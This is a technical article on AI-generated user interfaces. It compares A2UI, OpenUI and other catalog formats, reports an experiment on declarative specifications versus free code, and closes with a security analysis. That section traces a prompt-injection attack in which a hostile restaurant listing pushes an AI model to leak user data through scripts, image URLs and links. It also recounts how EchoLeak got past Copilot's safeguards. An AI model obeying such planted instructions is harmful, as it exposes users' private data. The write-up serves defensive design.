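OpenAI introduced Intelligent UI with GPT-6 on 7 October 2026. As Wheatley (2026) reports in *With GPT-6, ChatGPT's responses are much more visually appealing and interactive*, answers can now include graphics, buttons, forms and charts. ChatGPT determines when these would help and answers simple questions in text, but users can ask for an interactive version at any time. Free users began to get the feature the next day, according to *ChatGPT can now give you interactive answers* in Tom's Guide.

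In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a user asked how to put together a seven-speed bicycle and got a breakdown of the main parts, with pictures and a button to learn more. Another user asked for a plan for a lamb roast. The answer included pictures of the dishes and a recipe that recalculated the ingredients when the user changed the number of guests.

OpenAI has explained this only briefly, telling reporters that ChatGPT generates the visuals from a library of components that OpenAI had pretrained the GPT-6 models on. Pretraining usually means the first and longest stage of training, though OpenAI may have used the word more loosely with reporters. Either way, a model that learned the library in training shouldn't need a full description of the components in its instructions, whereas a model writing A2UI usually does. But a model that learned the library in training won't know a component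 that OpenAI adds later unless OpenAI describes it in the instructions or trains the model again.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the format that GPT-6 writes. The model might fill in a hand-built recipe card, describe a tree of components as JSON, or write code that imports them. The lamb recipe includes a calculation, but this doesn't reveal the format, because the user would see the same recipe in each case. A hand-built card could do the multiplication itself, a declarative format could call a function that the host already has, and generated code could contain the multiplication directly.

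OpenAI also has less need to publish its format. A2UI has to be public because a restaurant's agent and someone else's application must interpret messages the same way. OpenAI controls both GPT-6 and the application that displays its answers, so it can change the two together. But without seeing the format, outsiders can't determine whether an injected instruction could put new code on the user's screen or only rearrange approved components.

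### Other languages with a catalog

Like A2UI, the web company Vercel's json-render confines a model to a list of components. The model writes JSON, and a renderer turns it into an interface for a particular platform. *Generative UI*, a file of instructions for coding agents that shares its title with Google's paper, tells the model to use only predefined components and never to write JSX, the mixture of code and tags in the floor-plan sketch. The idea has spread beyond web development to *shinygenui*, a package for data applications written in the R language. It compares itself to json-render and A2UI but has a much smaller scope. Its developers choose a fixed set of components, and the model adds them to a canvas, updates them or removes them during a chat.

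OpenUI replaces JSON with a compact language much like A2UI Express. The language is organised by line, so the interface can appear piece by piece as the model writes. *Genui*, a VS Code extension, uses this language for prototypes and redraws the preview each time the agent saves its file. Thesysdev's *OUI-1* is a model for writing the language.

The languages handle mistakes differently. According to the tutorial *openui framework for generative ui*, OpenUI validates the output, drops the invalid parts and displays the rest. This suits a long report with one broken chart better than A2UI's all-or-nothing rule for connections between agents. It could be worse for a payment, because if the line stating the deposit is invalid, the user may get a working "Confirm and pay" button with no price above it. Developers could avoid this by putting the price and the button into one component, so that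 neither can appear without the other.

### Encouraged and enforced

All these systems have a library, but they treat anything outside it differently:

| System | What the model writes | If the model goes outside the library |
|---|---|---|
| A2UI | Component tree and data | Validation fails |
| json-render | JSON | The catalog doesn't allow it |
| OpenUI | Compact declarative language | The renderer drops the invalid part |
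| UI4A | Code | The code can still run |
| Intelligent UI | Not public | Not public |

UI4A encourages a model to use its registry. Training makes imports more likely, and importing a date field takes less work than writing one by hand. Encouragement may be nearly enough for appearance and accessibility. If 95 cards in 100 use the registry's button, most of the product will look consistent and most users will get a button that works with a screen reader. The other five are a minor problem that developers can gradually reduce.

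An attacker needs the model to write only one card, and will choose text that makes it do so. Prompt injection can override a preference learned in training. With an enforced catalog such as A2UI's, the same text may fool the model completely and still not get a component from outside the catalog onto the screen.

A host can't turn UI4A into an enforced catalog just by restricting imports. A card that imports only approved buttons can still contain loops, copy a phone number or try to contact a server. The host would also have to forbid raw HTML, direct browser access and most ordinary JavaScript, and the result would be close to A2UI.

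Enforcing the use of library components creates ongoing work for developers that encouraging it avoids. According to *Composer generative UI*, the documentation for a chat tool at MIT, developers must add each new component in four places, including a strict schema, the closed list that the renderer accepts and a description of its exact JSON. Under UI4A, a model that needs a floor plan can draw one straight away, and developers can add a properly built version to the registry later if enough people ask for it.

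## An experiment that gave the same tasks to both formats

*Shorter Is Not Cheaper* (Huang, 2026) gave four models the same 20 tasks in a declarative format and in free code, to test two benefits that developers usually expect from declarative formats besides security. They expect a description to arrive sooner and cost less because it is shorter than a program, and to fail less often because software can check it before anyone sees it. The descriptions were 25% to 48% shorter, but with reasoning switched on, no model produced them significantly faster, and they failed more often than free code on the first attempt.

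Earlier evidence on speed and cost was mostly indirect, like the token counts for UI4A in *Macaron-V1*, which didn't control for quality.

### A language for animations

Huang's tasks were animated explanations like those that Google Research's system writes as whole pages. *Generative UI* found that writing such a page can take a minute or more. The tasks covered physics, algorithms, network protocols, machine learning and probability, with four in each. One asked for a swinging pendulum and another for a binary search, which finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range. The user had to be able to change settings, such as the length of the pendulum.

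Existing component catalogs have nothing that recalculates an animation when the user moves a slider, so Huang designed a format called ExplainSpec. The sketch below uses its main parts but simplifies the details. It shows gradient descent, a method for finding the lowest point of a curve by taking repeated steps downhill:

```json
{
  "params": {
    "rate":  { "min": 0.1, "max": 1, "default": 0.1 },
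    "start": { "min": -8, "max": 8, "default": 8 } },
  "state": { "i": 0, "w": 0 },
  "steps": [
    { "compute": { "w": "start" }, "dur": "1" },
    { "repeat": 10, "steps": [
      { "compute": { "i": "i + 1", "w": "w - rate * 2 * w" },
        "dur": "0.5" } ] } ],
  "derived": { "loss": "w * w" },
  "expose": ["i", "w", "loss"],
  "objects": [
    { "type": "circle", "r": 8,
      "x": "=300 + 20 * w", "y": "=300 - 3 * loss" } ]
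}
```

The ball starts at 8 and moves to 6.4, then 5.12, approaching the bottom of the curve at 0. If the user drags `rate` to 1, each step turns `w` into `-w`, and the ball jumps between 8 and -8 without getting lower. The model doesn't have to write code for the slider, because ExplainSpec's runtime, about 600 lines of JavaScript, adds a slider for each parameter along with the playback controls. The runtime also recalculates the timeline whenever a value changes.

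The expressions in quotation marks look like JavaScript, but the runtime interprets them itself and accepts only functions on its list. The expressions can't contain loops, and the model can't define new functions. Repetition has to go in the timeline, as `repeat` steps or `while` steps that continue as long as a condition holds.

Huang also had to extend ExplainSpec while preparing the test, after finding that the language couldn't express the handshake that opens an internet connection. Such gaps are a common problem with catalogs.

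### Inspecting both formats in the same way

A grader can't easily compare a JSON document with a program, and watching hundreds of animations would be slow. Huang therefore required every explanation to provide the same small inspection interface. It lets testing software read the animation's length and settings, change a setting, jump to any moment and read the current values of named variables. ExplainSpec's runtime provides this interface automatically, whereas the model has to write it for a free-form page.

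For the ball, a checker would set the rate, jump through the animation in steps of 0.05 seconds and record `i`, `w` and `loss` at each step. It would then remove the repeats and compare the remaining sequence with one it had calculated separately. An explanation can run at any speed as long as each state lasts at least 0.3 seconds. For continuous motion, such as a thrown ball, the checker compares every sample with the formula. It tests each task at two or three settings, so an animation that ignores the slider fails.

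Huang validated the checkers before the models under test wrote anything. Coding agents that hadn't seen the checkers' code wrote a correct answer for each task in both formats, and all 40 answers passed. Huang then systematically damaged the recorded values, for example by dropping a state or swapping two states. The checkers rejected 1,408 of the 1,430 damaged versions, and the other 22 were acceptable under the rules of their tasks.

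This method checks the reported values but not the drawing. ExplainSpec draws the ball and reports its position from the same variables, so the two should agree. In a free-form page, the model writes separate code for the drawing and the report, so the report could be correct while the drawing is wrong.

### Jobs, repairs and frozen hypotheses

Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each answered all 20 requests three times in each format, which makes 360 jobs. Qwen3-14B, a smaller model that anyone can download, did the same once with reasoning on and once with it off, which adds another 240.

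The prompts for both formats contained the same task description and the same two worked examples, written in the format being tested. They were about equally long because the instructions for the inspection interface took up roughly as much space as the documentation for ExplainSpec.

Huang counted an answer as valid if it loaded without an unhandled error and its inspection interface was complete. After an invalid answer, the model received one repair prompt listing the errors a developer would see. This prompt never included the checkers' results, so a model had no chance to correct an explanation that ran but was wrong.

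Huang also wrote down the hypotheses and the analysis plan before the main run. Huang predicted that specifications would need fewer tokens and less time than pages, and would be valid at least as often, with the biggest advantage for the smallest model. Huang also expected correctness to differ, but didn't predict in which direction. Hashes of the prompts, tasks and checkers show that none of them changed during the run. Huang kept the plan private instead of filing it with an outside registry, and didn't freeze the analysis script, so readers have to trust Huang somewhat more than they would with a public registration.

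### Shorter answers that took as long

Validity and correctness below are shares of 60 jobs. "Correct" means the answer passed every test after any repair. Token counts and times are medians for first attempts, and answer tokens exclude reasoning.

| Model | Format | Valid at first | Valid after repair | Correct | Answer tokens | Total tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | HTML/JavaScript | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2,795 | 2,806 | 21.1 |
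| Opus 5.5 | ExplainSpec | 88% | 100% | 95% | 2,043 | 2,472 | 20.7 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | HTML/JavaScript | 100% | 100% | 95% | 2,558 | 2,595 | 13.6 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | ExplainSpec | 95% | 100% | 90% | 1,822 | 2,886 | 18.4 |
| Haiku 5.5 | HTML/JavaScript | 100% | 100% | 93% | 2,926 | 5,538 | 21.6 |
| Haiku 5.5 | ExplainSpec | 85% | 97% | 83% | 1,706 | 6,504 | 28.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning | HTML/JavaScript | 85% | 95% | 62% | 1,559 | 4,655 | 103.7 |
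| Qwen3-14B, reasoning | ExplainSpec | 13% | 33% | 17% | 906 | 4,513 | 95.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | HTML/JavaScript | 83% | 97% | 40% | 1,618 | 1,618 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | ExplainSpec | 10% | 32% | 3% | 982 | 982 | 18.1 |

Sonnet typically finished a specification about 5 seconds later than a page, even though the typical specification, at 1,822 tokens, was 736 tokens shorter. It usually started writing a page after about 0.9 seconds, but it reasoned for a median of 933 tokens before writing a specification and didn't start writing until 9.3 seconds had passed. Writing the specification then took about 9 seconds, compared with nearly 13 for the page.

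That 5-second gap could be due to chance, because times varied a lot from task to task. It is clearer that Sonnet saved almost no tokens, since its specifications used 99% as many in total as its pages when compared task by task. Haiku was slower with specifications. Only Opus used significantly fewer tokens in total with specifications, about 19% fewer, but this difference is not significant under a stricter correction for testing several measures at once.

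Repairs eliminated the specifications' remaining cost savings. In Huang's experiment, sixty first attempts from Opus cost $3.89 as specifications and $4.43 as pages. Repairs raised the cost of the specifications to $4.63, while no page from a Claude model needed repair.

Qwen3-14B lost its saving in a different way. It reasoned about as much for pages as for specifications, typically for more than 3,000 tokens, and the answer made up only about a third of its output for a page. The answer was about half as long for a specification, but even if the reasoning had stayed exactly the same, that would have cut the total output by only about 15%. When Huang turned the reasoning off, specifications arrived in 18 seconds instead of 29, but only 3% of them were correct.

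### JavaScript habits in a language that isn't JavaScript

All 180 pages from the Claude models were valid on the first attempt, as were 161 of the 180 specifications. Nearly all the other specifications were valid after one repair.

The difference in correctness is less certain for the Claude models. After repair, nineteen of their specifications and seven of their pages failed at least one test, but both formats scored perfectly on most tasks, leaving too few tasks to establish a difference. Some failures came from strict readings of the instructions. For instance, ExplainSpec counts its steps from 0, so eight specifications showed an extra starting state in tasks that count from 1. With more lenient checkers, and after Huang corrected a fault in the testing software, ten specifications and one page still failed. For Qwen3-14B, the gap between 17% and 62% is far too large to be chance.

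Many errors came from JavaScript habits that don't work in ExplainSpec. Models looked up values in ways that its expressions don't support, or called a list function on a variable that was still empty. They also often misused the equals sign, which marks an expression in a drawing property, like `"=300 + 20 * w"` in the sketch, but must not appear in fields that always hold expressions. With reasoning on, this mistake accounted for 39 of Qwen's 93 faulty specifications. A better-designed language wouldn't have such a rule, so part of the gap is due to ExplainSpec rather than to declarative formats in general. Genkit's most common error in A2UI Express, a label where a component belongs, is similar.

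The fault in the testing software arose because ExplainSpec's runtime was designed to catch errors during drawing and carry on. Five faulty specifications therefore looked valid, and their models never received a repair prompt. Once Huang fixed this, all five passed after a repair. A renderer that silently leaves out whatever it can't draw has the same drawback, because the model gets no error message to act on.

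### Unfamiliarity or planning

Opus reasoned before writing 51 of its 60 specifications but only 9 of its 60 pages, and Sonnet's figures were similar. Huang proposes two explanations, which may both be true.

One possible reason is that the models had seen a lot of JavaScript but saw ExplainSpec only in the prompt, so they may have needed to work out how to use it. The other is that ExplainSpec requires more planning. A programmer can write a loop and let the computer calculate the result, but ExplainSpec has no loops inside expressions and no custom functions, so the model has to recast the calculation as a timeline before writing anything.

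Huang thinks the pattern across subjects fits the planning explanation. For algorithms, which need the most elaborate timelines, Opus and Sonnet always reasoned before writing a specification and never before writing a page. The difference between formats was smallest in physics, where a formula often describes the whole motion. Qwen3-14B also reasoned more for specifications in the algorithm tasks, though not overall. But unfamiliarity could also explain the pattern, because an algorithm uses more of ExplainSpec's unusual features, while a formula for a pendulum looks much the same in either language.

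Training a model on ExplainSpec could show which explanation is right. If the extra reasoning for specifications disappears, the cause was unfamiliarity, and if it persists, the cause is probably planning. Developers could also add loops and functions to the language without training the model, which should help mainly if planning is the problem. Huang saved Qwen's reasoning text, so researchers could also read it to see what the extra reasoning was about, but the Claude software reported only the number of reasoning tokens.

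*String* (2026) provides some evidence for unfamiliarity. It describes a system whose apps are text files that agents operate with commands. After training on records of agents using the system, four small models generated 50–80% fewer tokens per task. One model went from about 346 tokens to 122, while its successes rose only from 12 tasks in 20 to 14. The test included apps missing from the training records, so the models must have learned the general format. But operating an app isn't the same as writing one, and many of the saved tokens had gone to malformed commands and retries rather than reasoning.

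Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested models on ordinary test questions in *The Format Tax*. They found that how much a model reasons depends on how hard the question is, both when it answers in plain text and when it answers in a format such as JSON. Fewer than 3% of the sentences in the reasoning mentioned the format. JSON itself therefore doesn't seem to make models reason longer. However, the formats tested were very simple, with one field for the working and another for the answer. ExplainSpec requires much more than putting a finished answer into a field, so this result is compatible with both of Huang's explanations.

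### Requesting a format and enforcing it

A format can also make the answer worse. Lee and colleagues gave ten models problems in competition mathematics, graduate science and logic, and compared free-form answers with those in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. With reasoning off, all six open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, lost accuracy on average. Three of the four commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost almost nothing or improved slightly when the prompt only asked for a format.

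Developers can also enforce a format during generation. At each step, software removes the tokens that would break the format, and the model chooses from those that remain. Lee and colleagues found that asking for the format caused most of the loss, and that enforcing it did little further harm to most models. The one large exception was GPT-5.4 nano, whose mathematics score fell by 59 points when the software forced it to write XML, because the model filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of solving the problem.

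*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about the cause. In its tests on easier school mathematics, also with reasoning off, requesting JSON had little effect, but enforcing it lowered scores by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. The difference in difficulty may explain some of this disagreement, since requesting JSON lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 9 points on Lee and colleagues' much harder mathematics problems.

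Either result gives some support to A2UI's change in version 0.9, which replaced schema enforcement during generation with a check of the output afterwards. The change avoids the harm if enforcement causes it. If the request causes it, enforcement wouldn't have prevented it, and recent commercial models seem to handle the request well anyway.

For weaker models, the most dependable remedy was to have the model answer in plain text first, then use a second call to put that answer into the required format. Results improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in only 2. An assistant could work out a booking the same way before writing the form. However, the second call roughly doubles the tokens, and the extra wait might not be worth it for a short form.

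### Small models that learn the format

Training makes the biggest difference to reliability, at least for small models. Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested this with A2UI in *Toward frontier-quality declarative UI generation at small-model cost*. According to Huang's summary, without training on the format, a 2-billion-parameter model produced valid A2UI for 3% of requests and a 4-billion-parameter model for 62%. After training, a 4-billion-parameter model came close to the quality of a leading model at a fraction of the cost.

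Even the untrained 4-billion-parameter model did better with A2UI than Qwen3-14B, over three times its size, did with ExplainSpec. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but the result suggests that forms and cards are easier to describe than animations.

*Macaron-A2UI* (Kong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar benefit from Mind Lab's training. Without seeing the schema, the trained model scored 75.6 on a benchmark of A2UI cards, more than the best of the leading models scored with the full schema in its prompt. Leaving out the schema also shortens every prompt, which a count of output tokens doesn't capture.

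The cost advantage here comes from using a smaller model, not from writing a shorter answer. That is probably a better reason to expect savings from A2UI, because it doesn't depend on how long the model thinks, but a company has to train the smaller model first.

Neither comparison included free code, which training can also help small models write better. In *WebUIProof* (2026), a test in which an agent operates generated web interfaces, training raised one 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 26% to 42%. The best commercial model in that test, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 46%. A fair test of training would therefore have to train a small model equally in both formats.

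### Questions turned into specifications

The strongest case for specifications comes from a task in which free-form code often ran without errors but answered the wrong question. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (Gathani, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied what-if questions about business data, such as how many customers would leave if complaints fell by half. The researchers recorded the meaning of each of 405 questions, including the data it covered, the user's goal and the limits that applied.

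They then asked three models to write a complete interface in a single attempt for 150 of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to produce a working interface in 17% of cases, GPT-5 in 21% and GPT-4o in 45%. Of the interfaces that worked, 36% to 82%, depending on the model, got at least one part of the question wrong.

One question was how far two kinds of advertising would have to increase for sales in Division B to pass $950,000, considering only weeks with fewer than 15,000 views of affiliate adverts. GPT-5 wrote a convincing page with sliders and a heatmap, which reported that sales could rise no higher than $933,027. Nobody could have found the code's two mistakes without reading it. It based its predictions on all the weeks in Division B instead of only those specified, and it tried such a coarse set of increases that the forecast barely changed.

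In the alternative system, a model writes only a specification. A simplified version for this question might be:

```json
{ "outputVariable": "Sales",
  "objective": { "setTarget": 950000 },
  "scope": { "Division": "B", "Affiliate_Impressions": "< 15000" },
  "experiment": { "experimentType": "goalSeek",
    "change": ["Paid_Views", "Google_Impressions"] } }
```

A compiler, ordinary software that the researchers wrote, turns this into the interface. It selects the right weeks before making predictions and searches for a solution the same way every time. For this question, it found increases that would bring predicted sales to $1,253,612.

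The two mistakes needed different remedies. A person could spot a missing `scope` by comparing four lines with the question. The poor search wouldn't have appeared in those lines, but the compiler avoided it because people had written the search in advance. Like a hand-built component, a prewritten search works only for the kinds of question that somebody planned for, and the researchers had planned for 11.

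Only 52% of the specifications were correct as first written, so the format didn't stop the models from misunderstanding questions. Targeted repair based on a list of typical errors raised that to 80%. Mistakes are easier to repair when each belongs to a named property than when they are spread through a program.

These results don't compare the formats as Huang's do, because the code had only one attempt, the specifications also had repair, and one of the three models differed between the two evaluations. Gathani and colleagues never compare the figures directly. They do show a kind of error that Huang's experiment had little chance of finding. Huang named every variable and settled every ambiguity in the instructions, so the models mostly had to carry them out. Gathani and colleagues used questions in everyday language, which the models had to interpret.

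Huang's repair prompt could fix a specification that didn't run, but not one that ran and was wrong. A2UI's validator has the same limit.

### From animations to booking forms

Huang's results apply most directly to a new language that a model has to learn from its prompt. Huang did not measure A2UI, and there are reasons to expect its overhead to be smaller for a form. The booking form at Lucia's has seven components and no timeline, so it needs little planning. If unfamiliarity is the main cause of the overhead, then the overhead depends on the catalog. A model may know A2UI's text fields and buttons well but still have to work out how to use a floor-plan component that one company has just added.

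The Claude models also ran at a low effort setting. At a higher setting, they might reason before writing pages too, which could narrow the gap. On the other hand, the comparison of answer lengths favored specifications, because each page had to include code for its own controls, while ExplainSpec's runtime supplied them for specifications.

Huang also didn't test streaming, which is one of A2UI's main advantages. But streaming can't begin until the model finishes reasoning. If Sonnet reasons for 9 seconds, the user sees an empty space for that long, however quickly the form appears afterwards.

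Free code is unlikely to be as reliable everywhere as it was in Huang's test, where the pages were short and the prompt included two complete examples. *WebUIProof* found that Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, failed to build 30% of general web interfaces but built all of the 3D simulations. In *UI2App*, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6's web applications nearly always ran, but its interaction score was only 36.8, the highest of the six models tested.

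Huang didn't test security or have anyone rate how the explanations looked or how well they taught. Huang concludes that the case for declarative formats has to rest on something other than shorter output, such as training, streaming, consistency, or the protection of a runtime that never executes the model's code.

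## A malicious restaurant listing followed through each design

A renderer that never executes the model's code prevents one kind of attack, but others remain. Suppose a user asks for a table at Lucia's, and an attacker has edited the restaurant's public listing to include a paragraph instructing AI models to put the user's phone number and travel plans somewhere the attacker can collect them. The agent has both because the user mentioned the trip earlier in the conversation and saved a phone number in the assistant's settings.

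The listing reaches the model as an ordinary result from a search tool. In its guidance for browser agents that use tools supplied by websites, Chrome for Developers (2026) names two routes of attack: contaminated tool outputs, such as this listing, and tool descriptions with hidden instructions.

This example assumes that the prompt injection works, because David C advises limiting the damage a successful injection can do. The attacker can influence whatever the model writes, but hasn't broken into the host application, the booking system or the user's device. The damage depends on what the host does with the model's output.

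### Generated code in the host's own page

In the most dangerous design, the model writes HTML and JavaScript, and the host inserts them into the page that contains the conversation. The attacker then controls a script that can read the conversation, copy what the user types into the booking form, and send requests to the host's server that appear to come from the user.

A content security policy normally blocks unknown scripts, but here the host has to let the model's script run or the form won't work. The browser can't separate the useful lines from the hostile ones. The policy's connection rules can still block requests to the attacker's server, but the script could use the host's own features instead, such as publishing the conversation through a "share" link.

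The page can be unsafe even if the model ignores the hidden instructions. Suppose it writes an honest booking page that displays the restaurant's description. It could do so with either of these lines:

```js
box.textContent = listing.description;  // the browser shows text
box.innerHTML = listing.description;    // the browser reads HTML
```

With the second line, any HTML in the listing becomes part of the page, and some HTML attributes run scripts. This is ordinary cross-site scripting, which the model's code accidentally allows. The tests of generated pages described earlier give no rate for this flaw.

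### The same code in a sandboxed iframe

If the host puts the generated page in a sandboxed iframe with its own origin, the script can no longer read the conversation or act with the user's login. The attacker still controls everything inside the frame, including the fields and whatever the user types into them.

The sandbox also does not protect information that the model has written into the page. If the model followed the hidden instructions, the phone number is already in the code, and the script only needs a way to send it out. The network rules therefore matter more than the sandbox in this attack.

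A policy that blocks every outside connection would stop most of the obvious routes, but many generated pages need pictures or maps. If the policy allows pictures from any server, the script can request one from the attacker's server and include the phone number in the URL. Pages generated by Google Research's system request pictures from the system's own server, so a host could use a tighter policy that allows only that server.

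A script can also send data by putting it in a web address and loading that address in the frame. The page's rules about connections and images don't cover this, so the host has to restrict which addresses its frames can load.

Even with all these rules in place, the page can ask the host to open a link or add a message to the conversation, though the host can refuse. It can also display a convincing request for a card number, which no sandbox prevents.

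### A prebuilt page that displays the listing

Now suppose the developers of a restaurant finder wrote the page in advance, and their server fills in the name, description and photograph. The attacker controls only those values. If the listing manipulates the model, the model can change the arguments of the tool call, but it can't add a field or a script to the page.

The page's safety depends on the same choice between text and HTML. If the developers insert the description as text, the user sees a paragraph addressed to AI models. If they insert it as HTML, the attacker's script can run for everyone who opens the listing, even if the attacker fools no model. The sandbox and the network rules then have to contain the script, as they would on a generated page.

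Developers do make this mistake in AI products. The security company Escape reported finding the same vulnerability in two AI chat boxes. In the code of one, it found a component that turned raw HTML into page elements, with no sanitiser afterwards to remove the dangerous parts.

A safe page protects the user's screen but not the agent, because the model usually also receives the description in the text version of the tool's result. The description could cause the model to call another tool.

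### An A2UI form

A2UI's *Catalogs* rules out "raw HTML, CSS, or executable scripts" from the agent, so if the model writes a script into the deposit line, a correct renderer shows it as text or removes it. The attacker can't use the form to read the conversation, and this protection doesn't depend on a correctly configured sandbox. This makes A2UI safer against this attack than either design that runs generated code.

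The attacker can still choose the wording, the data, the addresses of pictures and links, and the size of the form. Pkg Stats' *@a2ui/lit*, a copy of the documentation for one of A2UI's web renderers, warns developers to treat every interface description from an outside agent as untrusted. It lists phishing, scripts injected through property values, and layouts complex enough to slow the user's device as risks, and makes developers responsible for sanitising, content security policies and the isolation of embedded pages. The warning is about malicious agents, but an honest agent that has read a malicious listing can send the same messages.

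A property value is only data unless a component interprets it as something else, such as HTML. This is most likely in the text component, because it accepts Markdown, which web software usually displays by converting it to HTML. A pre-1.0 draft of A2UI's basic catalog allows simple Markdown without HTML, images or links, but this restriction appears only in the property's written description, which a schema validator doesn't enforce. A message with HTML in its text therefore passes schema validation, and the renderer has to make the HTML harmless.

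A2UI provides a shared package for its web renderers to do this. Pkg Stats' *@a2ui/markdown-it* describes it as combining markdown-it, which converts the text, with DOMPurify, which sanitises the result. Markdown-it's *Security* explains that the converter leaves HTML off by default and blocks several kinds of link that could run code. A developer who uses the package as supplied gets both protections, but one who writes a new text component may get neither.

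Paperclip, an application for companies, had a flaw of this kind in 2026. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Paperclipai/Ui package* (2026), Paperclip used one shared component to display Markdown throughout its interface, including comments, chat threads and approvals. The component replaced its library's check on link addresses with a function that returned every address unchanged. As a result, any logged-in member of a company could plant a link that ran a script, even though members supplied only text.

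### Pictures that carry data out

A photograph of Lucia's in an A2UI form needs very little description:

```json
{ "id": "photo", "component": "Image",
  "url": { "@path": "/restaurant/photo" } }
```

The user's device has to request the photograph from the address in the data model, and that address can contain other information. If the hidden instructions cause the model to use an address on the attacker's server with the phone number at the end, the device sends the number to the attacker as soon as the form appears. The attack doesn't require a script, and the user doesn't have to click anything.

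EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's email and files. Researchers at Aim Labs developed the attack and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025 (Reddy and Gujral, *EchoLeak*, 2025). The attacker sends an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves that email along with internal documents. It then writes an answer containing an image whose address includes confidential details, and the employee's software automatically requests the image.

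Microsoft had three safeguards, and the attack got past all of them:

- A classifier searched incoming text for instructions aimed at the AI. The email read like a request to its human recipient.
- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed an alternative way of writing them in Markdown.
- A content security policy blocked images from unapproved servers. One approved address belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other web addresses on request, so it passed the data along.

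Microsoft fixed the vulnerability on its own servers in May 2025, before its public disclosure in June, and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it in a real attack. Reddy and Gujral say such attacks were largely theoretical before EchoLeak. Willison (2025) disagrees in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calling EchoLeak an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products.

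Willison describes the danger as a combination of private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. An agent that knows the user's phone number and reads public listings already has the first two, and an image component can supply the third.

Copilot's answers were in Markdown, not A2UI, but A2UI's specification wouldn't have stopped this step. The draft catalog accepts any text as an image address, and version 1.0 of A2UI has no rule about which servers images may come from. Video and audio files raise the same problem.

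Data binding could make the leak worse than it was in Copilot. An A2UI function can assemble a picture's address from several values, including a field the user is still filling in. The renderer updates bound values immediately, so a device might request a new picture after every keystroke and send the contents of the field each time. The rule that typing alone doesn't send anything to the agent doesn't prevent this, because the picture can come from any server.

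A host can close this route by loading pictures only from servers it has chosen, provided none of them forwards requests as the Teams service did. It could also replace the basic image component with one that accepts an ID such as `lucias_dining_room` instead of an address, and use the ID to look up the picture. The agent could then show only pictures the host already has, which would be reasonable for bookings but too restrictive for a general search assistant.

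### Links, patterns and very large forms

Links are safer than pictures because A2UI's `openUrl` function runs only after the user does something. But a button's address can still come from the data model, so "View menu" could open the attacker's website with the phone number in the address. The host can limit links to known sites or show the full address before opening it. Limiting links is the stronger protection because users won't always read a long address.

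Of these risks, version 1.0 handles regular expressions most thoroughly. An agent might supply the pattern `(a+)+$`, which means one or more groups of one or more a's at the end of the text. If the user enters 30 a's followed by a b, the pattern can't match, but a simple matching program may try all 2<sup>29</sup> (more than 500 million) ways of dividing the a's into groups. Each extra a doubles the number. Version 1.0 bans such patterns in the basic catalog's own pattern-matching function but only recommends banning them in other functions that accept patterns. A developer who adds a search function to the catalog could therefore reintroduce the problem.

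A2UI has no comparable protection against very large forms. Version 1.0 sets no maximum number of components, and an agent can produce a great many from a short message by describing one row and repeating it over a list. A list of 1,000 values repeated within itself would require a million rows. A2UI's checklist for people who write renderers, which predates the final version 1.0, has no items on layout size, image addresses or sanitising. A developer could complete the checklist and still have a renderer with the problems described in the project's own warning. Hosts should set their own limits on the number of components, the depth of nesting and the length of lists, counting the rows after repetition.

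### What the form sends back

When the user presses "Confirm and pay", the form's values go to the agent, not to the person who edited the listing. But the hidden instructions may still be in the model's context, so a later form could send those values out in an image URL. If the agent doesn't have the user's phone number, it could first ask for it in an ordinary field. With `sendDataModel` switched on, the agent would also receive values that the button doesn't use. An attacker who runs the restaurant's agent would receive the values directly.

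A2UI limits what a form can collect. Bindings read only from the form's own data model, so an agent can't display or return a record from elsewhere in the host unless other software has copied it into that model.

The server has to check these values too. The slider at Lucia's stops at 8, but somebody could alter the software on their device and send a party size of 800. Microsoft's *Security considerations* for AG-UI, a protocol that can carry A2UI messages, recommends putting a trusted server between the user and the agent. That server accepts a few well-defined inputs, checks them, and builds its own messages to the agent.

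### When the decoder is the weak point

React had a flaw in the software that decodes such messages. React Server Functions let code in a browser call a function on a server. React turns the call into a web request, and software on the server decodes the request and runs the function. In *Critical Security Vulnerability in React Server Components*, React (2025) disclosed that an attacker could, without logging in, send a crafted request that made the server run the attacker's code. The flaw, CVE-2025-55182, received the highest possible severity score, 10.0.

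CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2025-041* (2025) attributes the vulnerability to unsafe deserialisation, in which the software turned incoming data back into program objects without adequate protection. Snyk's *Security Advisory* (2025) adds that the attack worked reliably in default configurations. An application that supported React Server Components could be vulnerable even if its developers hadn't written any server functions. Applications whose React code didn't use a server were unaffected.

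The hostile data in this attack travelled from client to server, while an A2UI form travels from the agent to the user's device. The React flaw therefore doesn't show that A2UI is vulnerable. The comparison is still useful because an A2UI renderer also decodes untrusted messages, looks up functions by name and evaluates calls inside other calls. A2UI's rules forbid an agent from supplying code, but a bug in the decoder could let an agent supply it anyway.

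Such a bug might also do more damage than a hostile generated page, because the generated page runs in an iframe, whereas an A2UI web renderer normally runs in the host's own page with the host's privileges. Running without an iframe gives A2UI its native appearance, but it also leaves no iframe to limit the damage if the renderer fails.

React received the report on 29 November 2025 and published a fix on 3 December. Eight days later, in *Denial of Service and Source Code Exposure in React Server Components*, React (2025) announced more flaws, which also affected the patched versions. Anyone who maintains an A2UI renderer should expect to issue urgent updates too. Website users can get an update the next time they load the page, but phone app users have to install it first.

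### Screening forms before the user sees them

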